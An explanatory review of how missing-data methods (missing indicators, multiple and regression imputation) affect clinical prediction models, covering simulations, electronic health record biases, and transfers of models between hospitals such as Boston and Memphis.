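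For clinics that measure everything, multiple imputation that included the outcome was the best general choice in both development and validation. It worked even when missingness depended on the outcome, but calibration was worse when missingness depended on the incomplete predictor itself. The sub-model for patients with complete data did well then, unless missingness also depended on the outcome. The results for indicators were similar because an indicator model with R = 0, like the sub-model, applies to everyone what the analyst observed in measured patients.

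For clinics that allow missing values, the safest approach was to handle them the same way in development, validation and deployment. This is partly true by definition, because the researchers calculated the bias of a validation method by comparing it with the method used at deployment. More informatively, validation methods that differed from the one used at deployment rarely estimated performance correctly. For example, multiple imputation in validation and mean imputation at deployment, a common combination in practice, gave biased estimates. The bias depended mainly on the validation method and much less on how the developers had built the model. Someone validating an existing model should therefore use the clinic's method, even if the developers used another.

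Tsvetanova and colleagues report similar results when the mechanism changed between the two datasets. Refitting the imputation models to the validation data reduced the bias but didn't remove it. They do not discuss how much the predictions of pattern sub-models worsened after such a change, which would have come closest to testing the 2020 warning. They conclude that a tool like QRISK would ideally consist of two models, one for patients with complete data and one for the rest.

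They repeated the comparison with real data on 6,600 patients who had lung surgery in Manchester or Liverpool, 204 of whom died within 90 days. The choice of method mattered less here. Multiple and regression imputation were interchangeable in validation, while mean imputation, complete case analysis and pattern sub-models gave quite different results from either. These data would have been a weak test of indicators anyway. The most frequently missing variable, a measure of how well the lungs transfer gas, was absent in 19.6% of the patients who died and 18.3% of those who survived, so its absence was hardly informative. The registry had also removed every variable with more than 20% missing values.

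Developers also need more patients when data are missing. Martin and colleagues found in simulations that when 60% of patients lacked at least one value, a model built with multiple imputation needed twice the usual minimum sample to be as reliably calibrated as one built on complete data.

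## What happens in health records when the reasons for measuring change?

In the lung surgery registry, patients who died lacked a gas transfer measurement about as often as those who survived. Electronic health records are usually different because they contain only what a doctor or nurse had some reason to measure, whereas all hospitals in a registry are supposed to complete the same list of fields. Doctors order tests when they suspect something, so patients with many results tend to be sicker than patients with few.

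Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied 272 common types of laboratory test in the records of all 669,452 patients treated at two Boston hospitals over one year. For many of the tests, the time of the doctor's order predicted death within three years better than the result did. A blood count ordered at three in the morning can give the same number as one from a yearly check-up, but the patient tested at night is probably much more ill.

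Many methodologists have tried to use this information. *Informative presence and observation in routine health data*, the 2020 review by Sisk, Sperrin's group and others, found 36 articles that proposed ways to do so, 24 of which added a missing indicator or a summary of the measurement process, such as the number of tests in the first 24 hours. The reviewers recommend that researchers consider such methods, but warn that the link between testing and outcome is unlikely to be causal, so it may not hold elsewhere. They also warn that clinics are far more likely to measure a predictor once they have introduced a model that uses it. Introducing a model therefore changes the setting, which fits poorly with the review's reassurance about models that stay in one setting.

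Whether a patient is tested also depends on more than a doctor's suspicions. *Potential source of bias in AI models* (2025) examined lactate tests, which help to diagnose septic shock, in 15,601 intensive care patients with sepsis at a Boston hospital. After adjustment for other characteristics, patients had about 10% more lactate measurements for each extra point on an organ failure score. But women had 6% fewer than men, and patients with a planned admission had 70% more than other patients. A model that learns from the presence of a lactate test therefore learns about hospital routines as well as illness, and those routines may differ at another hospital.

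### The curse of knowing

In July 2020, Groenwold published a paper of his own on what happens when doctors learn that a missing value affects the prediction, a problem he calls "the curse of knowing". The cautionary note he wrote with van Smeden and Moons followed two months later.

Suppose a cardiovascular risk model predicts a lower risk for patients whose cholesterol is missing, because doctors in the development data skipped the test for people who seemed healthy. Doctors who know this may start ordering the test for healthy-looking patients too, to get a proper estimate. The patients who still have no result are then a different group, perhaps people who refuse blood tests or rarely visit, and a missing result may no longer indicate low risk.

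Groenwold expects changes in testing habits to depend on how visible the predictors are. If hospital software flags high-risk patients automatically, staff may not know what goes into the calculation and may go on testing as before. If doctors fill in a score chart by hand, they can see every predictor, and their testing habits will probably change.

Hiding the predictors doesn't remove the problem, though. The 2020 review describes a feedback loop in models that update their predictions during a hospital stay. Nurses monitor a patient more closely after a high prediction, the extra measurements enter the record, and a model that associates frequent measurement with danger raises the prediction again. This can happen even if nobody knows how the model works. Ehrig and colleagues also raise the concern that a model with indicators may merely reflect a suspicion the doctor has already acted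 on. For example, a sepsis alert is of little use if it depends on the tests that doctors order when they suspect sepsis.

### Groenwold's synthetic test

To show how much a change in testing can matter, Groenwold generated records for 20,000 patients. Each had two characteristics, P and U, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The model could use P when it was measured, but nobody ever recorded U. The risk of the outcome depended on both:

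$$\text{logit}\,P(Y=1)=-5+3P+5U$$

About 34% of the patients had the outcome. P was missing in about half of them, according to

$$\text{logit}\,P(R=1)=3-2P-2U-4PU$$

so the value was usually missing in patients with low P and low U, who were also at low risk. This is like the doctor who sees no need for a cholesterol test.

He fitted one model with P and a missing indicator, and another after multiple imputation. He then applied both to 20,000 new records under four testing policies. A reference model, developed and tested with P measured in everyone, had a C-statistic of 0.663. The average errors below are in percentage points, and a positive error means the predicted risks were too high.

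| Whose P is measured in the new records | Indicator: C-statistic | Indicator: average error | Imputation: C-statistic | Imputation: average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same kinds of patients as before | 0.699 | −0.4 | 0.622 | −0.5 |
| A random half | 0.541 | −2.4 | 0.663 | −4.3 |
| Everyone | 0.663 | +10.4 | 0.663 | −4.2 |
| Nobody | 0.500 | −15.1 | not applicable | not applicable |

With the old policy, the indicator model did better than the reference model, even though half of its values of P were missing, because the indicator also carried information about U.

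With random testing, the same indicator was misleading. The model predicted a risk of about 20% for every patient without a value, although their average risk was now 34%, and it overestimated the risk of the others. These errors largely cancelled out in the average prediction. The Brier score was 0.234, slightly worse than the 0.225 from predicting the average risk for everyone. When every patient had a value, the model ranked them as well as the reference model, but its predictions were about 10 percentage points too high, as in the invented testing example.

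Multiple imputation looks much more robust in this table than it would be in a clinic. Groenwold used the outcome to impute P in the new records as well as in the development data, which a doctor can't do for a new patient. Using the outcome gave the imputed values the right relationship with it, so the C-statistic with half the values missing at random was exactly that of the complete data. Without the outcome, a single random draw for each missing value would give a C-statistic of about 0.58, and filling in the mean would give about 0.60. Both are still better than the indicator method's 0.541, but the advantage is roughly half as large or less. Groenwold also created only one imputed dataset, so this was single rather than multiple imputation.

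Groenwold presents the test as an illustration, based on one set of artificial data, and stresses that no method was best under every policy. He imposed the new policies himself, so the results show how large the damage could be if doctors changed their habits this drastically, but not whether doctors who use such a model do so.

### Tests within one setting

Studies that develop and test a model in the same place usually favour indicators or find that they make no difference. Such studies can show whether missingness is informative there, but they reveal little about van Smeden's warning, because randomly splitting one dataset keeps the missingness mechanism the same in both parts.

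*Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025) used records from a hospital in Leuven, Belgium, from 2012 and 2013 to predict bloodstream infections in patients with a central line, a catheter that ends in a large vein. The researchers split the data at random into development and test sets. Methods with missing indicators ranked first, with a C-statistic of up to 0.782. The researchers still urge caution, citing the 2020 note, because the best method may differ between hospitals and the missingness may change before anyone uses the model.

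In an older study of intensive care, *On Missingness Features in Machine Learning Models for Critical Care* (2021), Singh, Sato and Ohkuma showed that the benefit of indicators can depend heavily on the outcome. They trained neural networks on about 4,000 patients from one hospital system and tested them on about 4,000 others from the same system. Adding indicators raised the C-statistic from 0.830 to 0.842 for death in hospital and from 0.737 to 0.814 for length of stay, divided at three days.

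Ehrig and colleagues found no benefit from missing indicators in a simulation of longitudinal records. They generated 250 datasets, each with 250 older patients who had five yearly visits, and predicted falls. Gait speed, balance and the use of two kinds of medication were missing at about 20% or 50% of visits, under either MAR or MNAR. The C-statistic was close to 0.75 with or without indicators in every scenario, including those where they made missingness itself a cause of falls.

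This is weaker evidence against indicators than it seems. Between 46% and 63% of the imputed medication values were wrong, and the imputation used the outcome. The model also had a separate intercept for each patient, which could capture some of the information an indicator would otherwise add. Ehrig and colleagues describe no separate test data, and the missingness mechanism never changed.

### Moving a model from Boston to Memphis

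A study of two American teaching hospitals is a more relevant test. The researchers predicted which patients would soon need vasopressors, drugs that raise dangerously low blood pressure. They developed models in three groups of patients and tested each model in the other two. The groups were 12,999 intensive care admissions in Boston, and 2,137 intensive care admissions and 59,750 general ward admissions in Memphis.

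The models were logistic regressions with up to 97 predictors. Of these, 62 were physiological, such as vital signs and laboratory results, and 35 were indicators of whether staff had taken a measurement in the past hour, in the past eight hours or at all. The researchers fitted separate models for predicting one hour ahead, two hours ahead and so on, up to twelve.

The model with both kinds of predictor always did best in the group where the researchers had developed it, with a C-statistic between 0.82 and 0.89 for predictions four hours ahead. Some of this advantage is automatic, because they scored the models on the same patients they had used to fit them. But the combined model also did well when they developed it on the wards in Memphis and tested it in intensive care there, or the reverse. It beat the purely physiological model in 21 of these 24 comparisons.

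When the Boston models were tested in Memphis, the combined model performed best in only 2 of 24 comparisons. Boston models based on indicators alone often did no better than chance there. The patients also differed between the cities, but the purely physiological models were tested on the same patients, so the indicators are the most likely reason for the reversal.

The Boston hospital measured lactate in 66% of its intensive care patients in the first 24 hours, compared with 11% at the Memphis hospital. A patient without a lactate result was therefore unusual in Boston but typical in Memphis, so there was little reason to expect a coefficient estimated in one hospital to fit the other.

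As a compromise, the researchers then fitted the Boston model with the indicators but ignored them when making predictions in Memphis. This version consistently beat the full combined model and often beat the model that had never included indicators. The Boston model fitted without indicators had a bizarre relationship between average blood pressure and the need for vasopressors, but including them produced the expected one, in which patients with lower pressure are at higher risk. The indicators seem to have absorbed some of the effect of Boston's testing habits, much as they did in the Sisk simulation when the clinic measured everything.

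The compromise is promising, but the researchers only thought of it after seeing their first results, and it didn't clearly help the models developed in Memphis. Ignoring the indicators also shifts every predicted log odds by an amount that depends on how the analyst coded them. The shift doesn't affect the C-statistic, but a hospital would have to recalibrate the model before using its predicted risks.

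### Other tests between hospitals and regions

Results from sepsis models are mixed. Singh and colleagues trained networks on 20,336 patients from one American hospital system and tested them on 20,000 from another. When the networks classified whole stays, indicators raised the C-statistic from 0.889 to 0.907 and improved the Brier score from 0.045 to 0.039, despite the change of hospital. When the networks predicted sepsis hour by hour, as a bedside alarm would, the C-statistic was 0.766 without indicators and 0.757 with them. The indicators led to earlier detection but also more false alarms.

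The hourly result better reflects how a hospital would use the model. The record used to classify a whole stay can include tests that doctors ordered because they had already noticed the sepsis, and such tests probably indicate sepsis in any hospital. However, the small hourly loss can't be attributed to the move, because Singh and colleagues give no hourly result for the first hospital system.

They also describe the results of the 2019 PhysioNet Challenge, a public competition to predict sepsis that was the source of their data. The organisers withheld data from a third hospital system from the competitors. Scores dropped substantially on that data, and they dropped more for models with elaborate missingness features than for models with simple indicators or none. The models differed in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

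A 2026 preprint by Tohyama, cited in *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* (2026), is consistent with this. It compared the prediction of death from sepsis in two American intensive care databases, MIMIC-IV and eICU, and associated features of the measurement process with a larger shift between them.

Moving a model to a new region made much less difference in British general practice. In *Imputation Free Deep Survival Prediction with Conditional Variational Autoencoders*, Hong, Acharya and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on patients in London and tested them in North East England. The networks predicted chronic kidney disease, cardiovascular disease in people with type 2 diabetes, and death from any cause. The C-statistics for these three outcomes were 0.762, 0.572 and 0.706 with indicators, and 0.762, 0.567 and 0.702 with regression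 imputation. Practices in both regions belong to the same national health service, so their testing habits may differ less than those of the hospitals in Boston and Memphis.

The C-statistic may also be too insensitive to detect the problem. Hong and colleagues ran a simulation in which they knew each patient's true risk, so they could measure the squared difference between the predicted and true risk curves. They trained one set of models on records with the same missingness mechanism as the test data and another on records with a different mechanism, then tested both sets on the same patients.

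| Method | Error, same mechanism | Error, different mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Missing indicators | 0.158 | 0.171 |
| A fixed value of −1 for every gap | 0.214 | 0.251 |
| Mean imputation | 0.176 | 0.176 |
| Regression imputation | 0.167 | 0.166 |
| Hong and colleagues' own method | 0.158 | 0.163 |

These results fit van Smeden's warning. Indicators did better than either kind of imputation while the missingness mechanism stayed the same, and slightly worse than regression imputation when it changed. The error of the imputation methods barely changed. The models that filled every gap with −1, which works as a hidden indicator, deteriorated most. Yet the C-statistic of the indicator model only fell from 0.749 to 0.748. In the real British data nobody knows the true risks, so a similar loss of accuracy could easily have gone unnoticed.

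Hong and colleagues' own method also uses the missingness pattern, but a neural network first compresses it into fewer numbers, which limits how much any single missing value can affect the prediction. The method kept most of the benefit in the simulation and lost less when the mechanism changed.

Jeanselme (2025), in *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift*, goes further and argues that modelling the measurement process together with the outcome can make predictions transfer better to new settings than ignoring that process. This resembles the Boston compromise, since a model that accounts for testing habits may learn the biology more accurately. In a test, the joint model predicted death better than models that ignored the measurement process. But the data came from MIMIC-III, which covers a single Boston hospital, so the result doesn't show that the method would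 work in Memphis.

The same kind of test is needed for changes over time in one hospital. The Leuven researchers give the example of one of their predictors, a test for ciclosporin, a drug that suppresses the immune system. Doctors rarely ordered the test after 2017, so the value was missing for most patients from then on. An indicator fitted to the records from 2012 and 2013 would have treated all these patients as people whose doctors had seen no reason to test them. The researchers call for studies of how indicators perform under such changes, which may affect missingness more than they affect the measured values.
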